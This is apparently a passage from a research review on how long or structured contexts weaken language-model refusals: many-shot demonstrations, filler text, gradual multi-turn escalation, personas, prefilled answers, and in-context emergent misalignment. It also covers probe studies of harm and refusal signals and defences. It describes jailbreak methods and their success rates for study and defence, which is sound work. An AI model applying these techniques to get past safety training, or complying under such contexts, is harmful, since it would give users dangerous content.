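Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested parts of this table and reached conflicting conclusions.

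### Harmless and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues concluded that length is the main factor. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful demonstrations of different sizes, so that a full prompt held 128, 512 or 2,048 of them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens. It peaked early and then fell, and the number of demonstrations changed only the point at which the fall began.

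They then replaced the harmful demonstrations with other text of the same total length. One version used 512 harmless questions with helpful answers, and another mixed harmless and harmful exchanges in equal parts. Others used essays or "Lorem Ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. A further test repeated a single exchange until it filled the whole prompt.

Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones or better, most clearly in the Llama models, where they had the higher success rate at every length. Essays were more effective than harmful demonstrations in the Llama 3.1 models and in Qwen2.5-72B, although their initial peak came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens instead of 500 to 1,000. Meaningless text and a single repeated exchange also matched or beat harmful demonstrations in the Llama models, but these simpler kinds of filler were less effective in the Qwen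 models.

The essay result is the hardest to explain with the other three accounts. The essays contain no examples of an assistant complying with anything, so they give the model no pattern of answers to copy and no evidence about how an assistant behaves.

However, all these prompts opened with an instruction telling the model to drop its safety rules. The experiments therefore show that long filler can help a jailbreak already in the prompt, but they do not show that length alone defeats safety training.

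The attention account also doesn't easily explain the shape of the curve. The request's share of attention should shrink steadily as text is added, so success should rise steadily, but it fell in the middle of the range. Perhaps the opening instruction also lost attention as more text separated it from the request. The final rise would then need another cause, such as a shortage of safety training on very long prompts. Kim's team did not measure attention and acknowledges that its understanding of the mechanism is limited.

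A comparison with a base model suggests another reason why harmless filler was so effective. In Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, harmful demonstrations were more effective than harmless ones, as the evidence account predicts. The tuned version resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues note that Llama's developers reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. If that training taught the model to recognise runs of harmful examples, harmless filler would seem more effective by comparison, regardless of how its length affected attention.

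Kim's team also found that the negative log-likelihood in tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as they added demonstrations, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They took this as a reason to prefer success rates. But a success rate can therefore miss a shift in the model's probabilities, so equal success rates for two kinds of filler are weak evidence that the model treats them alike. The negative log-likelihood may also have fallen because of the added length rather than the harmful content, since longer contexts generally make text easier to predict.

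### Changing the share of harmful examples

Dai and Patel prompted models with demonstrations, written as earlier turns in a conversation, followed by a harmful request. The assistant complied in every demonstration. Dai and Patel kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied how many contained a harmful question from the user instead of a harmless one. If models learn only that the assistant complies, the result should depend on the total number of demonstrations and not on the mixture.

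The tests used 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were harmful. The harmful share made a statistically significant difference at all six lengths in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, and at four in GPT-OSS-20B, where compliance stayed low. With 2,808 answers per condition, even small differences can be statistically significant.

The next test held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones, which made the prompt longer. Dai and Patel fitted the results with

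log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ × log(H + 1) + β₂ × log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful demonstrations, and B is the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, harmless demonstrations have no effect. If length alone weakened refusal, β₂ would be positive in every model. The last column of the table gives the factor by which 31 added harmless demonstrations would multiply the odds of compliance, calculated from β₂ assuming natural logarithms.

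| Model | β₂ | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

Harmless demonstrations therefore roughly halved the odds of compliance in two models, although they made the prompts longer. This is strong evidence that length alone is not enough to cause compliance, at least at these lengths. The result fits the evidence account if harmless exchanges count as signs of an ordinary, safe assistant. The result for OLMo also fits if safe and unsafe assistants are equally likely to answer harmless questions. But nobody has measured those likelihoods independently, so the account can fit either result, and the agreement supports it less than it appears to.

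The small positive effect in GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret. Dai and Patel suggest that the model's training against harmful demonstrations may not have included mixtures.

Training also changed how OLMo responded to harmless demonstrations. Dai and Patel repeated the test on versions that its developers had published from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations would have raised the odds of compliance by nearly 40 per cent. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation and did not return after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The early version seems to have generalised from helpful answers to answering anything, as the pattern-continuing account would allow, and preference training apparently stopped it from doing so. This result comes from a single model family, and the researchers did not examine the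 model's internals to find the cause.

The order of the demonstrations also mattered. Dai and Patel arranged the same 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, next to the request, and placing them at the beginning or in the middle gave similar, lower rates. The gap between the first and last positions was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, while GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed. A formula based only on the number of demonstrations, like Bigelow's, or only on the number of tokens cannot produce this difference. The difference matches the finding by Chen's team that a refusal works far better at the end of a prompt than at the start.

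The researchers also tested whether a model could copy the format of the demonstrations without complying. They began every demonstration answer with the same short phrase and checked whether the model's own answer began with it too. Llama-3.1-8B copied a neutral opening, "Answer:", in 86.9 per cent of its refusals, so it could copy the format and still refuse. But when the opening expressed willingness to help, Gemma copied it in 52.1 per cent of its compliant answers and only 0.1 per cent of its refusals. If pattern-continuing heads cause jailbreaks, they must copy more than the format of the answers, at least in Llama.

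### Repeated asking and gradual escalation

A conversation that moves gradually toward a forbidden subject also grows longer, so if it leads to an unsafe answer, the cause could be either its length or the order of the questions. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 45 multi-turn jailbreaking methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) set out two competing explanations. The accumulation hypothesis attributes success to the amount of context, however it is arranged. The organisation hypothesis attributes it to how the harmful aim develops over the conversation, even when the amount of context stays the same.

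Their first experiment compared three ways of making 100 harmful requests: asking once, asking again with slight rewording after each refusal, and starting with safe related topics before moving gradually to the request. The last two were each limited to ten turns. GPT-4o scored answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any answer scored 4 or more. The table gives the percentage of successes.

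| Model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repetition barely helped, although it gave the model up to ten chances to comply. Li's team concluded that the results are consistent with the organisation of the context having an effect beyond that of its amount.

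The conversations being compared may differ in length, however, because the limit is ten turns rather than a fixed number of tokens, and refusals tend to be short. Their contents also differ in a way that favours escalation. After several failed attempts, a repeated conversation is full of the model's own refusals, whereas a successful escalation is full of its helpful replies. On the evidence account, refusals should make another refusal more likely, and a pattern-continuing head would have refusals to copy. Both accounts therefore predict the result without any special role for organisation. The comparison tests the attention account only weakly, because ten turns are short compared with the prompts in which Kim's team found their largest effects.

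A second experiment controlled the content more closely. Li and colleagues gave seven open models 50 harmful requests, each preceded by auxiliary questions labelled by level of malice. The questions either became steadily more malicious, stayed mild, or came in random order. The average success rate across the models was 89 per cent with escalating questions, 77 per cent with mild ones and 60 per cent with random order. Escalation never did worse than the alternatives, but mild questions came within 10 percentage points of it in five of the seven models. The exceptions were Llama-3, where escalation succeeded 82 per cent of the time and mild questions 46 per cent, and Gemma-2-9B, where the rates were 72 and 48 per cent.

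Random order reduced success most in the two Vicuna models, from nearly 100 per cent to 24 and 28 per cent, and made no difference in Mistral. A very malicious question near the start could draw a refusal that stays in the conversation. Escalation also puts the most malicious questions next to the request, where Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations have the most effect. Both explanations depend on what the recent context contains. Neither requires the model to follow a plan running through the whole conversation, though the organisation hypothesis is most easily misread as requiring one.

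### The same harmful text as behaviour or as information

The most tightly controlled test of content comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless financial advice, also begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later work found that a few examples in a prompt can have the same effect. The final question is harmless, so this is not strictly a jailbreak. Like the insult task, it tests whether context can make a model behave badly when it has nothing to refuse.

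Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice and then asked it 64 questions on broad subjects. The advice, worded identically, appeared either as an assistant's answers to earlier questions or, without those questions, as extracts from documents to consult. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies, and human raters who did not know the conditions checked a sample of 320.

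With advice about risky investments, 30.6 per cent of replies were misaligned after the demonstrations and 0.6 per cent after the documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. With advice about extreme sports, the gap was 31.6 points. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice the team tried for each subject. It was still 27 to 30 points on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime.

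A few hundred words of text produced this effect, so in-context conditioning does not require a long context. Harmful text alone is not enough, since documents containing the same advice did not produce the effect. Liu and colleagues found that a question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label presented the exchanges as bad examples or as other people's cases. Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised misaligned replies from 0 to 68 per cent.

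The team then replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of nearly equal length and kept the same request to continue. On the 35 unrelated questions, 54.3 per cent of replies in both subjects were misaligned with the harmful documents, and none were with the safe ones. The effect therefore depends on both harmful content and a cue to treat that content as behaviour to continue.

The evidence account can explain the main gap between demonstrations and documents, because reckless advice in a document is evidence about its writer but only weak evidence about how the assistant in the present conversation behaves. The pattern-continuing account also explains the gap, because demonstrations end with a place for the next answer and documents do not.

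In a further experiment, the harmful answers appeared as genuine earlier turns by the assistant. With no request to continue, at most 4.8 per cent of Gemini's replies were misaligned, and none of Grok 4.1's were. When the demonstrations were written as plain text within one message, Gemini gave misaligned replies to the same 35 new questions 53 to 68 per cent of the time. Neither account easily explains this, because an assistant's own earlier answers ought to be the best evidence of how it behaves and the most natural pattern to continue. Perhaps safety training protects the official conversation format better than imitations of it. Anil and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why changing the role labels sometimes made insults more likely.

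The apparent source of the text also mattered in one model, Grok. When Liu's team asked the models to continue the pattern of earlier turns, misaligned replies rose by about 45 percentage points in Gemini, whether the harmful text came from the assistant or from a software tool it had called. In Grok, they rose to 35 and 19 per cent when the text came from the assistant but stayed below 2 per cent when it came from the tool, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

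GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none of these effects in a small screening test, and the open models that the team tried showed no consistent gap with up to 128 demonstrations. In Gemini, with one set of financial advice, the rate of misaligned replies fell from 40.6 per cent with two demonstrations to 7.8 per cent with 64, as refusals became more common. If the demonstrations acted as steadily accumulating evidence, the rate would rise, though the researchers warn that they cannot separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of their content using a single set.

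The study explains little about the mechanism inside the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the team found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished the condition combining harmful text with a request to continue from the other conditions. Steering along it changed behaviour no more reliably than steering along control directions, so the direction may accompany the effect without causing it.

### Why the results conflict

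The four studies tested different lengths and counted different things as success.

| Study | Longest context in the main tests | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 128,000 tokens | An answer that GPT-4o judged harmful |
| Dai and Patel | 128 demonstrations | Any answer that a classifier did not mark as a refusal |
| Li and colleagues | Ten turns | A harmfulness score of at least 4 out of 5 at any point |
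| Liu and colleagues | Eight pieces of advice | A misaligned answer to a harmless question |

The findings conflict most sharply on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kim's team found that harmless exchanges worked better than harmful ones, while Dai and Patel found that harmless exchanges made compliance less likely. The most important difference is probably that Kim's prompts included a jailbreak instruction. After an instruction to drop all safety rules, a run of helpful answers may look like the assistant has accepted it, whereas without that instruction the same answers look like those of an ordinary assistant that has never been asked for anything dangerous.

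Differences in prompt length probably explain some of the conflict too. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so their longest prompts held at most about 64,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. Kim's team saw success rise most sharply near 128,000 tokens. Length may therefore matter little over most of the range but a lot near a model's limit, where the model may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the request's share of attention.

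The studies' measures of success also differ enough to matter. If the only test is whether the model refused, a vague or useless reply to a harmful request counts as compliance. Kim's judge could make this mistake, because its instructions said that a reply agreeing to the request was probably harmful. Kim's team also used only requests that models had refused without added text, so their rates started near zero, whereas Dai and Patel used a much larger and more varied set.

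None of the studies varied length, content and framing together, so they can't decide between the accounts. A researcher could fill prompts of several lengths, up to 128,000 tokens, with each kind of text in the first table, leave out any jailbreak instruction, and use the same judge and harmful requests throughout. A useful fifth kind of filler would be harmful questions that the assistant refuses. If losing attention is enough to cause unsafe answers, even thousands of tokens of refusals should eventually make the model comply. The other three accounts predict that the refusals would make it refuse more firmly.

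Repeating the experiment with and without the jailbreak instruction would show whether long prose can cause compliance or only strengthens an existing attack. If prose works without the instruction, restoring the model's attention to the request should bring back its refusals. If the refusals don't return, the attention account would fail even for long prose, the kind of context it should explain best. Comparing a base model with its safety-trained version would also show how much of the difference between harmful and harmless filler comes from training against many-shot jailbreaking.

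## Does the model still recognise the harm?

When context leads a model to answer a harmful request, the model's internal state may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so even though the model complies. Researchers usually check with a probe, a small classifier trained on recorded activations to tell harmful text from harmless text. In this section, a model "recognises" harm if a probe or a similar measure can detect it from the model's internal state.

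If the model still recognises the harm when it complies, a monitor that reads its internal state can detect the jailbreak, and developers need to repair the link between recognition and refusal. If the context has made the request look harmless to the model, that monitor will miss the jailbreak, and so will any defence that acts only when the model's internal state looks harmful. Developers would then need a separate classifier to judge the text itself, or a monitor trained on the kinds of context that cause this effect.

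### Conversations that make an answer look benign

The best evidence that context can make harm look harmless comes from Crescendo, the jailbreak that moves a conversation gradually toward a forbidden subject. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied its effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a version of that model hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that changes the model's internal states on harmful examples so that it cannot continue the harmful answer. The penalty for each example is

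penalty = max(0, cos(original state, new state))

The first penalty reaches zero once the new state is at right angles to the original one. A second penalty keeps the states for benign examples close to what they were.

Bullwinkel's team recorded both models' states on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign exchanges, each with one question and one answer. They mapped these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, and trained probes on them to label each token of an answer as harmful or benign. The probes labelled more than 99 per cent of the held-out tokens correctly. This figure is probably too high, because the team split the data by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets.

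The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how many of the most recent turns came before the final answer, which they kept fixed. The more turns they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the probe labelled as harmful. In most cases the share dropped sharply as soon as they included one earlier turn. On the map of the hardened model, the answer lay mostly in the benign region after the full conversation, and shifted toward the harmful region after a direct request. The map of the original model barely separated harmful from benign text, so the probe is better evidence for that model.

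Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each turn lacks openly harmful content, so the model's state stays in the benign region while the conversation builds up everything the final answer needs. This would also explain why circuit breakers worked badly against multi-turn attacks. The fine-tuning changed how the model responds to the states that single exchanges produce, and an answer late in a gradual conversation produces a different state. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time against the original model and 54.2 per cent against the model with circuit breakers. In tests by the developers of circuit breakers, the method had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8 per cent.

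To find out which part of the conversation mattered, the team first rewrote the whole exchange as one user message. The probe's readings barely changed, so the effect does not depend on the template tokens that mark who wrote what. Blocking the final answer's attention to the model's earlier replies raised the probe's harmfulness reading for that answer in some conversations but hardly changed it in others. Replacing the history with a direct request raised the reading every time. The user's questions therefore seem to account for much of the effect.

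The researchers acknowledge that the probe may be picking up some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. They did not test an unrelated conversation of the same length, which would have shown whether earlier turns on any topic make an answer look benign. Five conversations are also a small sample.

Work on individual words makes the general idea more plausible. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, found that context can change how a model represents a word, and that the change builds up across the model's layers. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) reports something similar for harmless material. When examples gave familiar concepts new roles, the model's internal arrangement of those concepts suddenly reorganised to fit the examples once there was enough context. With closely related concepts, such as the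 days of the week, the new arrangement appeared but did not displace the old one. Associations from pre-training therefore limit how far context can change a model's representations.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

There is also good evidence that a model can register harm and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

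score = cos(state, average for refused harmful) − cos(state, average for accepted harmless)

Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused make it possible to separate harm from refusal. These requests grouped by whether they were harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, but by whether the model would refuse at the last template token. The end of the request therefore mostly reflects harmfulness, while the end of the template mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. When Zhao's team left out the template tokens after the instruction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96 to 58.9 per cent in Llama 3, and by about 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

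Grouping alone does not show that the model uses either signal, so the researchers changed both. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's state tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

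Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal can outlast the refusal signal under some jailbreaks. They tested optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording and ready-made templates, but not long runs of demonstrations. Chen's team measured the drift into the benign region at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao's results suggest the model's state mostly reflects whether it is about to refuse or comply. The drift may therefore show that the model was about to comply, not that the request had come to look harmless.

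### Heads that stay active during an attack

Yin and colleagues traced part of the surviving signal to particular attention heads in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and measured how much each head up to that layer contributed to it. They compared benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same requests inside successful jailbreaks, including suffixes and many-shot prompts. Of about 10,000 attempted attacks, only 176 in Llama 3 and 378 in Llama 2 succeeded where the plain request had failed.

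The attacks suppressed 21 attention heads in Llama 3 and 20 in Llama 2, more than 60 per cent of them in the first four layers. Another 17 heads in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, mostly in layers 5 to 12, became more active. Yin and colleagues then pushed the output of the suppressed heads away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0 per cent in Llama 3 and 81.6 per cent in Llama 2. The same change to about 20 random heads gave rates of 4.0 and 10.2 per cent. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, but the team does not claim that real attacks work only this way.

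Both groups of heads responded about equally to the words of the harmful request, but the text that the attack added pushed the suppressed heads away from refusal and the others toward it. This doesn't fit the explanation that added text matters only because it takes attention from the request, since such text would contribute little in either direction.

To test how useful the surviving signal is, the team built a detector that needs no training. It adds up activations at the places in the model where harmful and benign inputs differ most, including many outside the two groups of heads. The table gives its average macro-F1 score over ten sets of test prompts, next to the score from treating the model's refusals as the detector. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses harmful inputs or flags benign ones.

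| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |

Llama-3-8B had the best result, slightly above that of WildGuard (0.880), a model trained specifically to detect harmful text. The other six results were below WildGuard's. On one set of adversarial prompts, Gemma-2B scored 0.270 by its own refusals and 0.976 with the detector. These models evidently retain a great deal of information about harm when they fail to refuse.

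These results do not separate long contexts from other inputs, and the study left out the MLPs. Yin's team calls the surviving activity "robust harmful features", but it found the heads using the refusal direction, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish from harmfulness. Some of that activity may therefore be a partial refusal signal, too weak to change the answer.

### Different attacks suppress different signals

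In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions for three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They took these measurements at the end of the prompt, as Zhao's team did, and again while the model was writing its answer. For the second measurement, they computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of harmful, benign and refusing answers. The table gives the results for successful attacks on Llama. Qwen showed similar patterns.

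| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model to adopt | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

For personas and rewording, the model detected harm in its own answer much as it did for plain harmful requests, even where it had not detected harm in the request. Chua and colleagues argue that this detection comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying. This fits the finding by Qi's team that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of the answer. The exception was disguising requests as code, which left little harm signal in the prompt and only a moderate one in the answer.

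The model complied with reworded requests even though the refusal signal was present. This contradicts the paper's more general statement that successful attacks suppress refusal in the prompt, and it means a strong reading on the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal. The readings during the answer show that a signal appeared at some point but not that it lasted, because the team took them at whichever token gave the highest value for each kind of attack.

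Chua's team and Bullwinkel's team both measured the model's internal state during the answer, with opposite results. Chua's team found that harm signals reappeared after a persona or a reworded request, while Bullwinkel's team found that the answer looked benign after a gradual conversation. The comparison is rough because the teams used different measures, but the difference could still be real, since a gradual conversation supplies a harmless setting for each part of the answer, while a persona leaves the harmful request openly stated.

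### From recognition to writing

If recognition and refusal are separate, something in the model has to turn recognition into refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, propose that attention carries information about harm and that MLPs in the late layers use it to make refusal words more likely. They call this second step "writing". They compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

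To measure recognition, the team trained probes on what each attention layer and each MLP adds to the residual stream. To measure writing, they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities before and after each addition and calculated

refusal score = log [P(refusal words) / P(compliance words)]

writing = score after the addition − score before it

Suppose refusal and compliance words are equally likely before an MLP acts, and refusal words are four times as likely afterwards. The score rises from 0 to 1.39, so the MLP has contributed 1.39 toward refusal. The team subtracted the same quantity measured on harmless prompts, so a component that favours refusal equally on every prompt does not count.

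Attention gave better readings of harm than MLPs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Post-training did not systematically improve these readings, because the base models already had the information. However, MLPs wrote more refusal after post-training in all 18 pairs, and the median share of their positive writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 to 64 per cent. In six reasoning models, harm remained readable throughout the chain of thought, but strong refusal writing appeared only where the final answer began. A weak refusal signal partway through reasoning may therefore be normal, and is poor evidence of how the model will answer.

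The causal test used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Weng's team ran each harmless prompt and, at the position just before the answer, replaced the outputs of several attention layers with those from the paired harmful prompt. They then repeated this while resetting selected later MLPs to their original outputs. If attention affects refusal through those MLPs, the reset should cancel most of the change in refusals. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless prompts each model refused, with reasoning turned off.

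| Model | No change | Attention outputs replaced | Replaced, with later MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the four models, attention from a harmful prompt made the model refuse harmless ones, and resetting the MLPs mostly undid this. As a control, the researchers reset either the MLPs or attention at the same later layers of those three models. Resetting the MLPs removed 27 to 83 per cent of the shift in the refusal score, while resetting attention removed at most 19 per cent and in two models enlarged the shift. Resetting randomly chosen sets of later MLPs also removed 30 to 84 per cent, though always less than resetting the selected ones, so many late MLPs evidently contribute to the shift.

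The support is weaker elsewhere. Replacing attention barely changed the answers of Qwen3.5-9B, or of any model with reasoning turned on. In the reverse test, giving harmful prompts the attention outputs of harmless ones raised the number of requests Gemma4-12B complied with from 4 to 22 out of 100, and had smaller effects in the other models. The models still refused most of the requests they had refused before, so the selected attention layers cannot be the only source of the harm signal. The score also converts each layer's state into words as if it came from the last layer, which may make late layers look more important than they are. Still, the account fits Frank's findings that a gate head had only a small effect on refusal by itself and that MLPs produced a substantial share of the refusal signal.

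Weng and colleagues also measured average harm recognition and refusal writing for several jailbreaks. Requests disguised inside other tasks showed weak recognition and fairly weak refusal writing, and succeeded most often. Reworded requests kept more of the recognition signal but also had weak refusal writing. Chua's team found the reverse for the same rewording method, with the harm signal suppressed and the refusal signal present. The teams used different models and read different parts of them, so neither result is reliable enough to settle how rewording works. Weng's averages include failed attacks. That may explain why GCG suffixes, which succeeded less often, showed nearly as much refusal writing as plain harmful requests.

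### A supplied opening and the early part of the answer

Prefilling is the clearest case of recognition without refusal, because the supplied opening of the answer comes after the request and cannot change the model's state at the end of the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an opening that agreed to the request cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100 to 3 per cent. A probe at the last prompt token gave the harmful prompts that now succeeded an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for benign prompts. The pattern was similar in three other small models, and prefilling also cut refusals in two larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

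The study located the failure by adding the harm direction back to the model's state at different points in the answer. Adding it over the supplied opening and roughly the next seven tokens restored refusal in 42 per cent of cases, about the same as adding it throughout the measured part of the answer (41 per cent). Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6 per cent, even at double strength.

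A stronger test used the model's own refusals. The study averaged the model's state early in its answers, with and without the supplied opening, and added the difference between the two averages back on 100 new harmful prompts. Refusals rose to 74 per cent, while a random change of the same size restored no refusals. The same change raised refusals of benign prompts only from 12 to 18 per cent, so it did not make the model refuse everything.

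Another experiment in the study shows why such controls matter. Replacing the model's entire state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did an average state from benign prompts. The replacement probably just interrupted the supplied opening, and the model then returned to its usual refusal.

One independent researcher did the work, and the main causal tests used two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Some parts are exploratory, such as the 70-prompt test with a weakened opening and a test of harmful intent without harmful wording, which used 24 sets of prompts in one model. The probe's scores also depended on phrasing, averaging 0.97 on harmful prompts like those it was trained on but only 0.49 on harmful prompts from another source. Comparing prompts from one source avoids this problem, but a monitor in general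 use could not avoid it.

The result does not carry over directly to readable context placed before the request, because that context can change how the model represents the request. A monitor at the end of the request is therefore well suited to catching prefilling but may miss an attack that builds up gradually over a conversation.

### When a readable signal has no effect

A successful probe shows only that information about harm is present. The states of Weng's base models already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts before post-training had taught the models to refuse. A chat model might likewise carry a signal that a probe can read but that has little effect on its answer. The fault would then lie in how the later layers use the signal, and improving recognition would not help.

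*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a similar gap on harmless tasks. Models formed new representations from their context about equally well under two prompt formats, but predicted the next word less well in one of them. The stronger evidence about refusal therefore comes from experiments that change a signal and observe the effect on the answer, such as Zhao's question about harm and Weng's replacement of attention outputs. Bullwinkel's main result depends on a probe and a map, so it shows that the model's state changed but not that the change caused the model to comply.

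Whether the model still recognises harm seems to depend on the kind of context. Gradual conversations and some disguises appear to weaken the harm signal, while personas and supplied openings leave it largely intact. There is little evidence on many-shot jailbreaking. Yin's team tested many-shot prompts but combined the results with those from other attacks. The demonstrations are harmful, but the final request could still look ordinary beside so many similar ones. Researchers could test this by tracking the harmfulness signal at the end of the final request, and the refusal signal at the template tokens, as they add demonstrations. If only the refusal signal fell, a monitor reading the end of the request could still detect the attack however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

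## What defences reveal about the mechanism

Each defence against jailbreaks changes the model or the prompt, so it can also test why context affects the model's answers. Success alone is little evidence for any one explanation, because a model can refuse more often for many reasons. For instance, Chen's team almost stopped many-shot jailbreaking by placing an example of a refusal after the request, but the theory behind this defence did not explain why the example had to come last. We usually learn more from the conditions under which a defence fails and from what else it changes.

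### Training on the attack itself

Anil and colleagues tried to train many-shot jailbreaking away. They fine-tuned a model on prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, each prompt ending in a benign answer, and measured how likely harmful answers were after up to 30 demonstrations. Training made a harmful answer less likely without demonstrations, but adding demonstrations still raised its probability about as fast as before. The intercept of the power law rose, and the slope hardly changed.

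Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The team took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet gone through this stage and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training mix with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. A separate model scored the answers and penalised harmful ones. Devoting up to half of the mix to these prompts did not qualitatively change the result, and neither kind of training significantly changed the floor K.

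All four accounts are consistent with this result. Training could lower the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, start the model from safer weights, or strengthen a refusal signal that does not grow with the prompt. If attention to the request shrinks as the prompt grows, a stronger refusal signal would still shrink too. The result does show that training on ten demonstrations did not teach the model to discount demonstrations in general.

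By contrast, after enough supervised training, adding examples of benign answers no longer made a benign answer more likely. This fits the evidence account, in which more evidence for a nearly certain behaviour changes little. But this ceiling would appear under any account, because the model had already learned to give those answers.

A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because an attacker cannot fit enough demonstrations into the prompt to overcome it. However, Anil's team found that combining demonstrations with another jailbreak lowers the intercept again. Readers therefore cannot judge how well the protection will hold from a single success rate in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. They would need results at several prompt lengths to tell whether a defence raised the intercept or flattened the slope.

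### Refusals before the prompt and a warning after it

The 2024 study also tested two defences that change only the prompt. One placed 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, before the many-shot prompt. The other opened the prompt with a paragraph warning that the question might be a trick and closed it with a short reminder. Against 205 demonstrations, the refusals cut the attack success rate only from 61 to 54 per cent, while the warnings cut it to 2 per cent.

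The paper's main text presents these figures as results for deception requests, but its appendix describes a test on 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because undefended attacks with 205 demonstrations succeeded on 73 per cent of deception requests and on an average of 59 per cent across the four categories.

The refusals lowered the log odds of success by about 0.3, and the warnings lowered them by about 4.3. The refusals' small effect makes sense if each example counts equally, because there were only 20 refusals and 205 compliant answers. It is harder to reconcile with Bigelow's formula, which gives the earliest examples the most weight. The formula covers only runs of one kind of example, but it can be extended by assuming that each refusal counts against compliance and that the discount follows the order of the prompt. With α at 0.5 and g at 1, the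 205 compliant answers alone give evidence of 14.3. Putting the 20 refusals first reduces this to √225 − 2√20, or about 6.1. That drop of about 8.2 would be far larger than the measured 0.3.

The warnings, like the refusal that Chen's team added, are hard for the attention account to explain because they are extra text that competes with the request for attention. The account could still hold if the final reminder, an instruction to check whether answering conflicts with the model's principles, leads later heads back to the request. This is a guess, because the study did not measure attention.

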